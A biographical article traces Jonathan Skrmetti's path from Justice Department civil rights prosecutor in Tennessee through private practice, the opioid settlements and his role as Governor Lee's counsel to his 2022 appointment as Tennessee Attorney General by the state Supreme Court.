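# Jonathan Skrmetti's career from federal prosecutor to Tennessee Attorney General

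## Education and work as a federal prosecutor, to 2014

Jonathan Skrmetti has been the Attorney General and Reporter of Tennessee, the state's chief lawyer, since September 1, 2022. The state Supreme Court appoints the attorney general for eight years. In *Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti*, the Tennessee Attorney General's Office lists lawsuits against the social media company Meta and the gaming platform Roblox among his main work, but he spent most of his first decade as a lawyer prosecuting federal crimes.

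A state attorney general works mostly on civil matters. The office defends the governor, state agencies and state statutes in court, files suits on the state's behalf, and gives officials legal advice. In *Application for Tennessee Attorney General and Reporter*, Skrmetti (2022) put the Tennessee office's load at about 10,000 cases a year, nearly all of which staff lawyers handle. The office also represents Tennessee in every criminal appeal, though local district attorneys bring the original charges. Federal prosecutors have a narrower and more direct job. They work with federal agents on investigations, take the evidence to grand juries, charge people under federal criminal law and argue for their conviction.

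State consumer protection laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce them in court. When a company's conduct affects many states, several attorneys general may conduct a joint investigation, lawsuit or settlement, known as a multistate action. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, limits how far they can rely on their own states' statutes.

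Skrmetti's application is the fullest source for his life before 2022. It is his own account, signed on July 29, 2022, and addressed to the judges who would choose among the applicants. US Justice Department press releases confirm his role in all six criminal cases he called noteworthy, although some details differ.

### Education, computing jobs and clerkship

Skrmetti studied philosophy at George Washington University from 1995 to 1999, then took a second bachelor's degree, in philosophy, politics and economics, at Oxford from 1999 to 2001. In 1999 he wrote code for nuclear power plant safety software at Proto-Power Corporation in Groton, Connecticut, and from 2000 to 2001 he was a system administrator at Hertford College, Oxford. He thus had some practical experience with software before he had any in law, and he later taught cyberlaw part-time at the University of Memphis.

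Skrmetti entered Harvard Law School in 2001 and graduated *cum laude* in 2004. As editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, he managed its budget and more than a hundred student staff. In 2002, the journal had published his article on warrantless searches of homes. He was also an officer of the Law School Republicans and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. He spent the summer after his first year as an intern in a Justice Department section dealing with criminal tax appeals, and he won a Harvard fellowship for graduates starting legal careers in the federal government.

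From August 2004 to August 2005, Skrmetti clerked for Judge Steven Colloton of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, one of the regional courts just below the US Supreme Court. He recalled that Colloton liked to prepare for cases by discussing them at length with his clerks instead of exchanging memos.

### The Civil Rights Division, 2005–2010

Skrmetti's first prosecuting job was in Washington, as a trial attorney in the Criminal Section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which prosecutes hate crimes, abuse of official power and trafficking. He began on a temporary assignment prosecuting domestic violence misdemeanors. The section's lawyers travel around the country to join local federal prosecutors on particular cases, but by his account he spent the overwhelming majority of his time after that assignment on cases in West and Middle Tennessee.

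The prosecution of Juan Mendez, who ran a sex trafficking ring from Nashville, shows most clearly how such a case developed. In September 2006 Greg Swearngin, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, was working on a drug investigation when an informant told him that underage girls were working in Memphis brothels. Agents and police then raided seven locations at once and detained 27 people. Phone records and interviews led them to Smyrna, near Nashville, where they found a 13-year-old girl from rural Mexico. She could describe the ring's leaders, Mendez and Cristina Andres Perfecto. Andres Perfecto had recruited her with the promise of a restaurant job.

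Skrmetti prosecuted the case with Steve Parker, a federal prosecutor in the U.S. attorney's office in Memphis. The first to plead guilty, in January 2007, were three low-level members of the ring who had worked at the brothels. According to the Justice Department's *Three Memphis, Tennessee Men Sentenced for Role in Sex Trafficking Ring*, two were sentenced to 60 and 41 months for child sex trafficking, and the third to 16 months for money laundering and enticing someone across state lines for prostitution. Other defendants admitted conspiracy to harbor illegal immigrants or failure to file a required statement about an immigrant. Prosecutors could therefore convict people around the ring without proving that each of them had coerced a victim.

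Perfecto pleaded guilty in August 2007 and Mendez that December. Mendez admitted supplying two girls for commercial sex, knowing that they were juveniles and that force, fraud and coercion were used to make them do it, according to the Justice Department's *Memphis Man Pleads Guilty to Forcing Two Juveniles into Prostitution*. On June 27, 2008, he received 50 years in prison. Perfecto later received 190 months, and nine other defendants pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *Nashville, Tennessee, Woman Sentenced on Sex Trafficking Charges*. Charities looked after the victims during the case, and Skrmetti wrote that the most satisfying part was helping the youngest get a T-visa, an immigration status for trafficking victims, so that she could rejoin her family in the United States.

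He regarded *Mendez* as an early use of the Trafficking Victims Protection Act against an international conspiracy, and the case led him, Parker and the two lead agents to train investigators in the United States and abroad. In 2010 he received the U.S. Attorney General's Award for Distinguished Service, one of the Justice Department's highest honors, for his work on the case. He did not move to the Memphis prosecutors' office until 2011, though some biographical accounts attach the award to his time there. His application also lists three special achievement awards from the Civil Rights Division, its Victim Rights Award for 2008 and its special commendation for 2009, and two commendations from the director of the FBI.

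His first federal case was about police corruption. Arthur Sease IV, a Memphis officer, conspired with colleagues to rob suspected drug dealers and resell what they took. Typically, a uniformed officer pulled over a car and seized the drugs and cash inside. Sease once arranged the sale of stolen cocaine to another dealer, then stopped the buyer's car, stole the cocaine back and sold it again. The robberies counted as federal civil rights crimes because the officers used state power to seize people and property unlawfully, which the law forbids even when the victims are drug dealers. Two Memphis officers who had heard about the thefts, Tony Parks and Thurmond Richardson, set up an undercover operation that caught one of Sease's partners and produced evidence against Sease.

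Skrmetti supported Parker as second chair at the trial. In February 2009 a jury convicted Sease on all 44 counts, and Chief Judge Jon McCalla later sentenced him to life plus 255 years. Five other people pleaded guilty and received sentences ranging from probation to ten years. Sources differ on the number of robberies. Skrmetti's application gives 19, the number investigators had identified by the time of trial. The Justice Department's *Former Memphis Police Officer Found Guilty on 44 Counts* gives 16 and one attempt, and its *Former Memphis Police Officer Sentenced to Prison Term of Life* gives 15. The totals may differ partly because some include robberies that investigators attributed to the whole group, while others include only those that prosecutors proved against Sease.

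Two more cases from these years concerned white supremacist violence. On February 9, 2008, Eric Ian Baker and two other men broke into the Islamic Center of Columbia, a mosque south of Nashville, burned it down with Molotov cocktails and painted swastikas on it. According to the Justice Department's *Last Defendant in Tennessee Islamic Center Burning Pleads Guilty*, Baker admitted that they acted "because of the religious character of the property", a motive that made the arson a federal civil rights offense. He pleaded guilty to destroying religious property and using fire to commit a felony. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Man Sentenced to 183 Months in Prison for Burning Islamic Center* (2010) lists Skrmetti as one of two prosecutors. Skrmetti also said that the defendants led a group called the Aryan Alliance and hoped to set off a nationwide race war, but neither claim appears in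 the department's accounts of the plea and sentence.

Skrmetti and two assistant United States attorneys handled the case of Daniel Cowart, of Bells, Tennessee, according to the Justice Department's *Tennessee Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Commit Murders of African-Americans*. Cowart had plotted with Paul Schlesselman of Arkansas to go on a killing spree against Black people that would end with the assassination of Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate. Skrmetti described the intended victims as Black schoolchildren, while the department referred more generally to dozens of African-Americans. Police arrested both men in October 2008, before they could carry out the plan. Cowart pleaded guilty to eight charges, including conspiracy, threatening a presidential candidate, several firearms offenses and damaging religious property, for shooting out a church window. He received 14 years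 and Schlesselman 10.

### The Memphis office, 2011–2014

In January 2011 Skrmetti moved to Tennessee and became an assistant United States attorney for the Western District, which includes Memphis and Jackson. He now handled a general federal caseload that extended beyond civil rights to wire fraud, tax fraud and gun crimes, but he still focused on trafficking, official misconduct and hate crimes.

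Skrmetti was one of three prosecutors in the federal case against Dale Mardis, which he started on in Washington and finished in Memphis. Mardis had killed Mickey Wright, a Shelby County code enforcement officer, in April 2001. Investigators never found Wright's body. Mardis pleaded no contest to a state murder charge, and in January 2008 a federal grand jury indicted him for killing Wright because of his race. He could have faced the death penalty, and his lawyers fought the case hard before he pleaded guilty in March 2011, on the eve of trial. While preparing for the sentencing, prosecutors and investigators discovered that Mardis had also murdered Henry Ackerman in 1998. They confronted him on July 1, and he confessed. According to the Justice Department's *Tennessee Man Sentenced to Life in Prison for Racially-Motivated Killing* (2011), he then dropped his objections to the recommended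 sentence and accepted life without parole, along with a life sentence in state court for Ackerman's murder.

Skrmetti was first chair, or lead trial lawyer, in the domestic sex trafficking case against Terrence Yarbrough, a Memphis pimp known as "T-Rex". Yarbrough drew in vulnerable women and girls, some as young as 15, with promises of love and family, and beat them if they refused to work. He did not plead guilty, so the government had to prove the coercion to a jury. Ten victims testified. Jurors also saw the "T-Rex" logos he had tattooed on four of them and a letter praising one for not screaming during a beating. Jail recordings helped show how he withheld victims' money and identity documents to keep them from leaving. In December 2012 the jury convicted him on ten sex trafficking counts and one count of conspiring to commit food stamp fraud, a scheme he had run with his mother and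 another woman while in custody. He was sentenced to 44 years and eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Sex Trafficker Terrence “T-Rex” Yarbrough Sentenced to Serve 536 Months in Prison*; Skrmetti's application gives the term as 44 years.

Skrmetti and Parker wrote about this experience in a 2013 *University of Memphis Law Review* article, "Pimps Down: A Prosecutorial Perspective on Domestic Sex Trafficking". Trials like Yarbrough's were the exception for Skrmetti. In four of his six listed prosecutions the main defendant pleaded guilty, and he estimated that he had negotiated at least several hundred plea agreements over his career.

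### The Torah scroll case and the 2018 law

In January 2013, about 50 students and staff from the Margolin Hebrew Academy in Memphis stopped for the Sabbath at a hotel in Jackson on their way to a ski trip. They left prayer books and a Torah scroll (a parchment of the first five books of the Hebrew Bible) in a meeting room overnight. Justin Shawn Baker, a hotel security guard, defaced them with antisemitic and Satanic graffiti and spat on the scroll.

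A federal grand jury charged Baker with one count of violating the civil rights of the students and teachers. The Justice Department's *Tennessee Man Indicted on Federal Civil Rights Charge* (2013) lists Skrmetti among three prosecutors and gives the maximum penalty as one year in prison. Baker pleaded guilty that December, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Tennessee credited only the other two prosecutors in *Jackson Man Pleads Guilty To Federal Civil Rights Charge* (2013). In March 2014 Baker was sentenced to the full year and ordered to pay the school $9,999.99. He served the year concurrently with a four-year state sentence, according to JTA's *Ex-security guard gets federal sentence for defacing Torah scroll* (2014), so the federal case could not have added much to his time in custody.

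The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, formally congratulated Skrmetti on the prosecution. He thought the misdemeanor charge was too weak to reflect the value of the scroll or the distress of the people who found it. Several years later, Skrmetti wrote, he worked with Congressman David Kustoff to make sufficiently serious destruction of religious property a federal felony. Their work had overlapped during the Mendez case, when Kustoff led the federal prosecutors' office in Memphis as US attorney.

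The result was the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Religiously Affiliated Institutions Act of 2018* (2018), which President Donald Trump signed on September 28. It amended section 247 of the federal criminal code, which covers damage to religious property and the use of force or threats to obstruct worship. Previously, an offender who used fire or explosives faced up to 20 years in prison even if nobody was hurt, but vandalism without weapons or injury carried a maximum of one year. The act raised that maximum to three years where the damage exceeds $5,000. If the restitution order fairly reflects the damage in Jackson, a similar crime charged under section 247 would now exceed that threshold.

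An earlier draft of the bill, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Religiously Affiliated Institutions Act of 2017* (2017), reserved the three-year penalty for damage by fire or explosives, so graffiti on a Torah scroll would have remained a misdemeanor. By the time the bill reached the House floor on December 11, 2017, the $5,000 test had replaced the fire-or-explosives condition.

The only evidence for Skrmetti's part in this is his own account. The committee justified the bill by citing a surge in bomb threats against Jewish institutions and the burning of mosques, and Kustoff's speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Protecting Religiously Affiliated Institutions Act of 2017* (2017), also focused on threats, including several against a Jewish community center in Tennessee. Still, the $5,000 provision closes the gap Skrmetti had complained about, and Kustoff, as a former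 US attorney in Memphis, was an obvious person for him to approach.

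## Private practice, chief deputy and counsel to Governor Lee, 2014–2022

In 2014, after almost a decade as a prosecutor, Skrmetti left the Memphis prosecutors' office for Butler Snow, a law firm in the same city. He was senior counsel there until 2015 and a partner from 2016 to 2018. He worked mostly for companies, on commercial litigation, product liability and government investigations.

Skrmetti counted two investigations that ended without charges among his biggest successes at the firm. In one, several agencies investigated allegations of complex fraud against a Fortune 100 company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The other was a federal and state criminal investigation of insurance fraud and public corruption, which also involved a Fortune 100 client. He named neither company, so nobody can check these accounts against public records. He also defended clients against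 speeding tickets in municipal court. As a member of the firm's data security and privacy team, he helped clients develop privacy policies, which he described as work he did in addition to his main work, litigation.

### The Regions Bank case

The only Butler Snow case that Skrmetti identified by name was a dispute over an unpaid mortgage. Joe and Kimerly Brown bought a house in Eads, Tennessee, in 2003 and refinanced it with a loan of about $1.2 million, which later passed to Regions Bank. They stopped paying in October 2010 and sued the following year to prevent foreclosure. In a May 2012 settlement, they agreed to pay $590,000 within 90 days or let the bank foreclose uncontested, but they didn't pay and still fought the foreclosure. Judge Clement (2018), in *Joe W. Brown et al. v. AmSouth Bank et al*, counted eleven cases in seven state and federal courts.

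Regions bought the house at the foreclosure sale in 2013 but could not evict the Browns, and in 2015 it hired Butler Snow. By Skrmetti's account, the couple had stalled the eviction by convincing various courts that some other court had jurisdiction. In March 2016 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the settlement and called the Browns' arguments frivolous. Skrmetti and his colleague Randall Noel represented the bank in a parallel state case, where they relied on res judicata, the rule that a party cannot sue again over a claim a court has already decided. The trial court dismissed the Browns' suit, and the Tennessee Court of Appeals agreed on March 14, 2018. The appeals court also dismissed a second appeal over the order giving Regions possession because the Browns' brief did not follow its rules, according to the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Regions Mortgage, et al. v.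 Joseph Willie Brown, et al*.

Skrmetti wrote that the bank got the house back, and he called the case a glaring example of abuse of the legal system. He was an advocate describing his opponents, but the judges were nearly as harsh. Clement quoted a bankruptcy court's finding that Joe Brown had engaged in a scheme to "delay, hinder or defraud" Regions.

### Teaching, politics and a bid for the federal bench

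Skrmetti began teaching cyberlaw at the University of Memphis law school in 2012, while he was still a prosecutor, and continued until 2015. The school named him its adjunct professor of the year in 2014.

He also became active in Republican and conservative legal circles. Skrmetti was president of the Federalist Society's Memphis lawyers chapter from 2014 to 2018, vice-chair of the Shelby County Republican Lunch Hour Club from 2015 to 2018, and general counsel of the county party in 2018. He sat on the legal advisory board of the Beacon Center of Tennessee, a free-market think tank. In 2018 he and Matthew Cavedon published an article in the Federalist Society's review on *Gundy v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about how much lawmaking power Congress may give the executive branch. From 2014 to 2017 he was also on the board of Restore Corps, a nonprofit that helps trafficking survivors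 in West Tennessee, and he gave it free legal advice.

In 2017 he applied to become a federal district judge, but he did not get the post.

### Chief deputy attorney general

Herbert Slatery, Tennessee's attorney general since 2014, hired Skrmetti in late 2018 as chief deputy attorney general, the office's second in command. In the office's announcement, *Attorney General Slatery announces Jonathan Skrmetti as Chief Deputy*, Slatery cited his experience with complex civil disputes and high-profile criminal cases, and said his expertise in cyberlaw and data security would be "especially valuable". Slatery expected him to start in January, but Skrmetti gave December 2018 as his start date.

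As chief deputy, Skrmetti oversaw the office's legal work and managed about 160 attorneys in fifteen litigating divisions, whose work ranged from tax collection and environmental law to criminal appeals and consumer protection. He also proposed an office reorganization and helped carry it out, recruited and interviewed lawyers, and reviewed salaries. He thought these duties left him too little time to learn any one case well enough to lead it in court. In three years, he appeared in court only for settlement conferences in the opioid litigation.

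### The $26 billion opioid settlement

By October 2019, states, local governments and tribes had filed roughly 2,600 lawsuits over the opioid epidemic, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Several states wary of $48 billion opioid settlement proposal*. A single judge in Ohio was overseeing many of the federal cases as multidistrict litigation, which lets one court manage similar lawsuits from around the country before trial.

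Meanwhile, the attorneys general had jointly investigated whether the three big drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, had met their legal duty to report suspicious orders from pharmacies. They had also examined whether two manufacturers, Johnson & Johnson and Teva, had misled patients and doctors about how addictive opioids were.

A company had little reason to pay billions to a few states if thousands of other governments could go on suing it, so a small group of states bargained for the rest and then tried to persuade them to join. On October 21, 2019, Slatery and the attorneys general of North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Texas announced a $48 billion agreement in principle with all five companies. It consisted of $22 billion in cash and $26 billion in addiction treatment drugs, their distribution and data tracking, according to the North Carolina Department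 of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Announces $48 Billion Settlement Framework with Five Companies* (2019). The same day, four of the companies settled with two Ohio counties. In the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Four Lead State Attorneys General Release Statement on Opioid Settlement News* (2019), the four attorneys general welcomed that settlement as a step toward a global deal.

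WKYU reported that some other governments thought the offer inadequate. West Virginia's attorney general, Patrick Morrisey, said any deal that ignored his state's unique losses should be rejected outright. The talks went on for almost two more years. The group of lead states grew from four to fourteen, and Teva dropped out to negotiate separately.

*Attorney General Slatery Leads $26 Billion Agreement with Opioid Distributors/Manufacturer* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2021) gives the final terms, announced on July 21, 2021. The distributors would pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion over nine. The 2019 proposal had included $26 billion in drugs and services, but this $26 billion was all cash, up to $4 billion more than the cash offered in 2019, even though one company had since left. More than two-thirds had to go to opioid treatment and prevention.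 The states divided the total by a formula that combined population with overdose deaths, the number of residents with a substance use disorder and the volume of opioids prescribed, which partly addressed complaints like Morrisey's.

States then had 30 days to sign on, and local governments in those states had up to 150 days. The deal would take effect only if enough states and local governments joined, and a state received its maximum payment only if its local governments joined too. Every Tennessee county and every Tennessee city of at least 25,000 people joined, and the state secured its full share of more than $600 million over 18 years. Fifty-two states and territories had signed by February 25, 2022, when Slatery announced final approval in *Opioid Distributors and Johnson & Johnson Commit to $26 Billion Agreement* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2022).

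The distributors also agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that would show them and state regulators where drugs were going and how often. Previously, each company could see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy could spread large orders among several suppliers. The distributors had to keep sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids for ten years.

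Skrmetti described himself as a "front-line negotiator" for one of the lead states from 2019 to 2021. Slatery didn't name him in either announcement, which is not unusual for a deputy, but the Tennessee Supreme Court also called him a negotiator of the settlement when it appointed him. He had left the office by the time the settlement received final approval, though its main terms had been in place since July.

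### The Purdue Pharma bankruptcy

Tennessee negotiated separately over Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Skrmetti wrote that he was involved in the 2019 talks that drove the company into bankruptcy. He then negotiated with Purdue, its owners in the Sackler family and some of its creditors, and supervised Tennessee's day-to-day negotiators. The state helped lead work on a bankruptcy plan that would settle claims against both the company and the Sacklers. He wrote in 2022 that the company and its owners had agreed to pay over $5.5 billion, most of it to fight the opioid crisis.

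A 2024 US Supreme Court ruling ended that deal by undoing a bankruptcy plan that a court had already confirmed, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*. The ruling barred nonconsensual third-party releases, as reported in Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*. This meant that a bankruptcy plan could not shield people such as the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from lawsuits by claimants who had not agreed to it.

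The parties negotiated again and reached a $7.4 billion settlement. More than 99% of voting creditors supported the new plan, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's lawyers at Davis Polk. The bankruptcy court confirmed the plan on November 18, 2025. On April 28, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Purdue in a related criminal case, which Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, described as a last necessary step. The plan took effect three days later, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026). Knauth (2026) reported that Purdue closed and that Knoa Pharma, a new entity focused on treating opioid addiction, replaced it. The settlement bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and pays for treatment and prevention over 15 years, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma,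 Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. The total is nearly $2 billion more than the minimum Skrmetti cited in 2022, but the plan took effect almost four years after he wrote.

### Technology cases

Skrmetti wrote that he was "substantially engaged" in the office's work on big tech as well as opioids. He said he also helped plan antitrust suits against the world's most powerful companies. He did not name the companies, but his description fits two multistate antitrust suits that Tennessee joined in December 2020. In one, the states accused Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. In the other, they accused Facebook of buying up or shutting out potential rivals.

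There is little independent evidence of what Skrmetti contributed. In the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Statement on Tennessee Supreme Court’s Selection of Jonathan Skrmetti as Attorney General*, Slatery noted that Skrmetti "saw the initiation" of some of the office's antitrust and opioid cases, which shows that he was there at the time but not what he did. Since he made no court appearances outside the opioid talks, he must have contributed to the technology cases through strategy, supervision and dealings with other states. He also spoke regularly on technology law. In 2019 he spoke to privacy professionals in Nashville about the office's role in data security, and in 2020 he moderated panels for state attorneys general on digital contact tracing and cryptocurrency regulation.

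Skrmetti's public role is clearer in the dispute over a version of Instagram for children. In May 2021 a large group of attorneys general urged Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to drop the plan. Skrmetti argued publicly that the service would get children used to social media at an age when they were psychologically vulnerable. On November 18, 2021, Slatery announced that he was helping to lead a nationwide investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Skrmetti was still chief deputy but left within weeks. The investigation eventually led to the lawsuit against Meta that he brought as attorney general. The office's TikTok investigation became public in March 2022, after he had left.

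### The Supreme Court vacancy and Governor Lee's office

Skrmetti was one of eleven applicants for the Tennessee Supreme Court seat left vacant by Justice Cornelia Clark's death in September 2021. Ballotpedia's *11 apply for vacant Tennessee Supreme Court seat* (2021) also lists his colleague Sarah Campbell, a lawyer in Slatery's office. A council was to interview the candidates on December 8 and 9 and send three names to Governor Bill Lee, whose choice needed approval from both houses of the legislature.

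Skrmetti withdrew from consideration for the high court vacancy, though he later wrote that he "was not selected". On December 8, as the interviews began, Lee announced that he was hiring Skrmetti as general counsel, the governor's chief legal adviser, according to the Associated Press' *Tennessee AG’s aide joins gov’s office, drops high court bid*. Skrmetti replaced Lang Wiseman. In the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Appoints Jonathan Skrmetti as Chief Legal Counsel*, Lee cited Skrmetti's "significant experience" but did not mention the court vacancy.

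As the governor's counsel, Skrmetti managed two deputies and an assistant, down from 160 lawyers, and worked on laws before they passed as well as on the lawsuits that followed. By his rough estimate, reviewing and drafting legislation took up 25% of his work, legal research and administrative law 20% each, litigation strategy 15% and contracts 10%. Ethics and judicial selection, the process he had just been through as a candidate, took up 5% each. He was also the executive branch's chief ethics officer, assessed clemency requests and sat on the governor's budget team.

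Slatery had been counsel to the previous governor, Bill Haslam, before becoming attorney general. Skrmetti applied to be attorney general on July 29, 2022, less than eight months after becoming Lee's counsel.

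## Selection by the Tennessee Supreme Court in 2022

Skrmetti applied to the Tennessee Supreme Court's five justices because Tennessee is the only state whose Supreme Court appoints the attorney general. Article VI, section 5 of the state constitution gives the court this power. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to ThinkTennessee's *Protecting an Independent Judiciary* (2022). Governors appoint the attorney general in five others, and the legislature does so in Maine, according to the Tennessee Farm Bureau's *Tennessee's Attorney General Selection Process* (2021). Tennessee is also the only state whose attorney general is an officer of the judicial branch.

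### How independent the office is

The method dates from 1870. A new governor cannot bring in a new attorney general, and an attorney general seeking another term does not have to raise campaign money or win votes. The public has only indirect influence. The governor appoints the justices, the legislature confirms them, and voters decide every eight years whether to keep them.

Although the long term protects an attorney general's independence in office, the justices have tended to pick people close to the governor. Skrmetti was the third attorney general in a row who had recently been legal adviser to the sitting governor, as WPLN noted in *Legal advisor to Gov. Bill Lee tapped as next Tennessee attorney general*. The previous two were Robert Cooper, a Democrat, and Slatery, a Republican.

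Independence is still the main argument for having the Supreme Court choose the attorney general. Slatery praised the method for that independence and warned that giving lawmakers a vote would create a "political office", according to the Associated Press' *Tennessee bill to put AG selection process on ballot fails*. Chief Justice Roger Page said the attorney general must have a "finger on the pulse of all three branches", as quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Herbert Slatery III completes final day of eight-year term as Attorney General*. An attorney general chosen by politicians in one branch might find it harder to give the others unwelcome advice.

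Critics answer that an official with this much power should be more accountable to the public. They argue that the system became less democratic in 1994, when yes-or-no retention votes replaced popular elections for the justices. The Associated Press (2014) reported that only one sitting justice had ever lost such a vote. State senator Mae Beavers also saw a conflict of interest, complaining in 2015 that the attorney general was "chosen by judges that he himself interviewed and helped put on the bench" (Associated Press, 2015). The Senate voted 23–9 that April for an amendment that would have let voters elect the attorney general, but the amendment never took effect.

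### Attempts to change the method

Some lawmakers also wanted more say over when Tennessee sued the federal government. In 2021 Senator Paul Bailey complained that Slatery had repeatedly refused to join lawsuits the legislature wanted. Bailey sponsored a bill to give the state's work in federal court to a solicitor general elected by lawmakers and "beholden" to them, as Yu reported in *Tennessee lawmakers want to take over AG's power to file federal suits* (2021).

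Skrmetti, then chief deputy, testified against the bill. He argued that complex disputes often involve related cases in state and federal court, which two separate offices would struggle to coordinate. Steve Mulroy, a law professor at the University of Memphis, objected on constitutional grounds that the bill would take power from one branch and give it to another. The committee advanced the bill after Bailey promised to address Skrmetti's concerns, but the attorney general's office was still representing Tennessee in federal court when Slatery's job came open in 2022.

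Bailey said Skrmetti's testimony was the first time the office had contacted him about the issue. Senator Ken Yager thought the bill came partly from poor communication between Slatery's office and legislators.

Yager sponsored the reform that came closest to success. His Senate Joint Resolution 1 would have kept the Supreme Court's power to nominate an attorney general but required the justices to vote in open court, with each vote on record. Both houses of the legislature would then have had 60 days to confirm or reject the nominee, who would have taken office automatically if they failed to vote. After a rejection, the court would have had 60 days to name someone else. The resolution would also have cut the term to six years. In the Washington Examiner's *Senate approves constitutional amendment to change how Tennessee attorney general is selected*, Yager argued that the constitution's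 framers had wanted directly elected officials to have a role in the appointment.

One objection to the amendment was that lawmakers might repeatedly reject nominees and leave the state without a chief lawyer. The text in Ballotpedia's *Tennessee Selection of Attorney General Amendment (2022)* partly addressed this by keeping an attorney general in office until a successor was confirmed, but that would not have helped if the attorney general had died or resigned.

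An amendment must pass both houses in two successive General Assemblies, as Tennessee calls its two-year legislatures, with a two-thirds majority in each house the second time. It then goes to voters at the next governor's election. In 2019 the resolution passed the Senate 27–3 and the House 74–19. The Senate approved it again in March 2021, by 25–7. A House subcommittee then rejected it by voice vote, without debate, on March 15, 2022, the date given in LegiScan's *Comments*. Even if the House had passed it, voters would not have decided until that November, after the court had to fill the post.

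### Six applicants and a 4–1 vote

Slatery, who was 70, told the court in a letter on May 10, 2022, that he would not seek another term, according to the Associated Press's *Tennessee Attorney General Slatery won't seek another term* (2022). Applications opened on July 15 and were due at noon on July 29.

Six men applied, and the Associated Press' *6 apply for upcoming Tennessee attorney general vacancy* gave their backgrounds. Don Cochran and Michael Dunavant had been US attorneys under President Trump from 2017 to 2021. Cochran had led the Nashville office and was teaching law at Belmont University, while Dunavant had led the Memphis office and was chief investigative counsel to the state comptroller. Jerome Cochran was an administrative law judge and former Republican state representative, and Culver Schmid managed the Knoxville office of the law firm Baker Donelson.

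Skrmetti and Bill Young were the two applicants who had worked in the attorney general's office. Young had held several posts there, had been a judge in Nashville and had run the state courts' administrative office. He was now executive director of the Tennessee Bureau of Ethics and Campaign Finance. He and Skrmetti had taught a session on election ethics together at the attorney general's office that year.

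The justices interviewed all six in public in Nashville on August 8, and the court streamed the hearing online. Each applicant had ten minutes to introduce himself and could share that time with supporters. Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general and the dean of Belmont's law school, spoke for Don Cochran. Under rules published beforehand (Tennessee Supreme Court, 2022), anyone in the building could speak against an applicant for three minutes, and the applicant had three minutes to reply. The interviews themselves had no time limit.

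The justices asked applicants how they saw the attorney general's role, what part partisanship should play in it, what their strengths were and how they had handled failure, according to The Star News Network's *Tennessee Supreme Court Interviews Applicants for Attorney General* (2022). One justice asked Skrmetti what obstacles the next attorney general would face. "The number one challenge is going to be recruitment and retention," he replied, citing a hot legal market and high recent turnover in the office, WPLN reported. He had written in his application that every lawyer in the office could earn significantly more elsewhere.

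On August 10, twelve days after the application deadline, the court announced that it had chosen Skrmetti. Page and Justices Jeffrey Bivins, Holly Kirby and Sarah Campbell signed the order, and Justice Sharon Lee dissented. Republican governors had appointed the four in the majority, and Phil Bredesen, a Democrat, had appointed Lee, as Kruesi noted in *Tennessee Supreme Court picks Skrmetti as attorney general*. Lee did not explain her dissent, and the party split alone does not show that the disagreement was political. She may have preferred another applicant or objected to something about Skrmetti.

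The order made public how each justice had voted. In the past, the justices chose attorneys general in private and kept their votes secret, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Constitutional amendment would give Tennessee Legislature a hand in attorney general selection*. The court thus met part of Yager's demand for openness five months after his amendment failed.

The conflict of interest that Beavers had complained about in 2015 was harder to avoid in 2022. Campbell was a former colleague of Skrmetti's and had won the Supreme Court seat he sought in 2021. Governor Lee chose her after hiring Skrmetti, whose new job included work on judicial selection. Skrmetti's application did not mention any role in her nomination, and he would have had a majority without her vote.

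In explaining the choice, Page said Skrmetti had spent most of his career in public service and had the necessary "breadth of experience and vision", and he praised Skrmetti's "deep understanding of Tennessee government and our judicial system", according to the Tennessee Supreme Court. Skrmetti had made much the same case for himself in his application. Page did not explain why the court preferred Skrmetti to Young, who also had broad experience.

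Slatery called Skrmetti "an excellent choice" and cited his leadership experience in the office. Governor Lee swore him in on September 1, the day after Slatery's term ended. Skrmetti became Tennessee's 28th attorney general and the second Republican in the post since Reconstruction, after Slatery. The state's new abortion ban had taken effect a week earlier.

### What Skrmetti told the court he would do

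Skrmetti proposed to run the office mainly as a manager. He would delegate most litigation, especially what he called the "bread-and-butter cases" over injuries, debts and taxes. Many of these would reach him only when he had to sign a settlement. He would more closely supervise the few cases involving large sums or serious constitutional questions, and he might draft or heavily edit filings in the most important ones. He also expected to work personally on the office's formal legal opinions, major multistate cases and sensitive advice to legislative leaders.

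Skrmetti preferred to make decisions by consensus. He admitted that this was slower but thought lawyers who usually had a say would more readily accept "the rare instance of autocracy".

Skrmetti thought he could delegate most duties more easily than relationships with the governor, legislative leaders and other states' attorneys general. He promised lawmakers' statutes "a robust defense" and offered to help legislators write bills that were more likely to survive a court challenge. After the complaints about Slatery's office the year before, this message was useful, even though the legislature had no vote on his appointment. He also pointed out that the office's consumer protection, antitrust, tobacco and false claims cases brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, which lawmakers could spend without raising taxes.

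Skrmetti said the attorney general should defend state officials in the executive branch while disrupting their work as little as possible. He also thought the attorney general should resist "federal encroachment" and keep matters that properly belonged to the state under state control. He didn't say which federal policies he meant.

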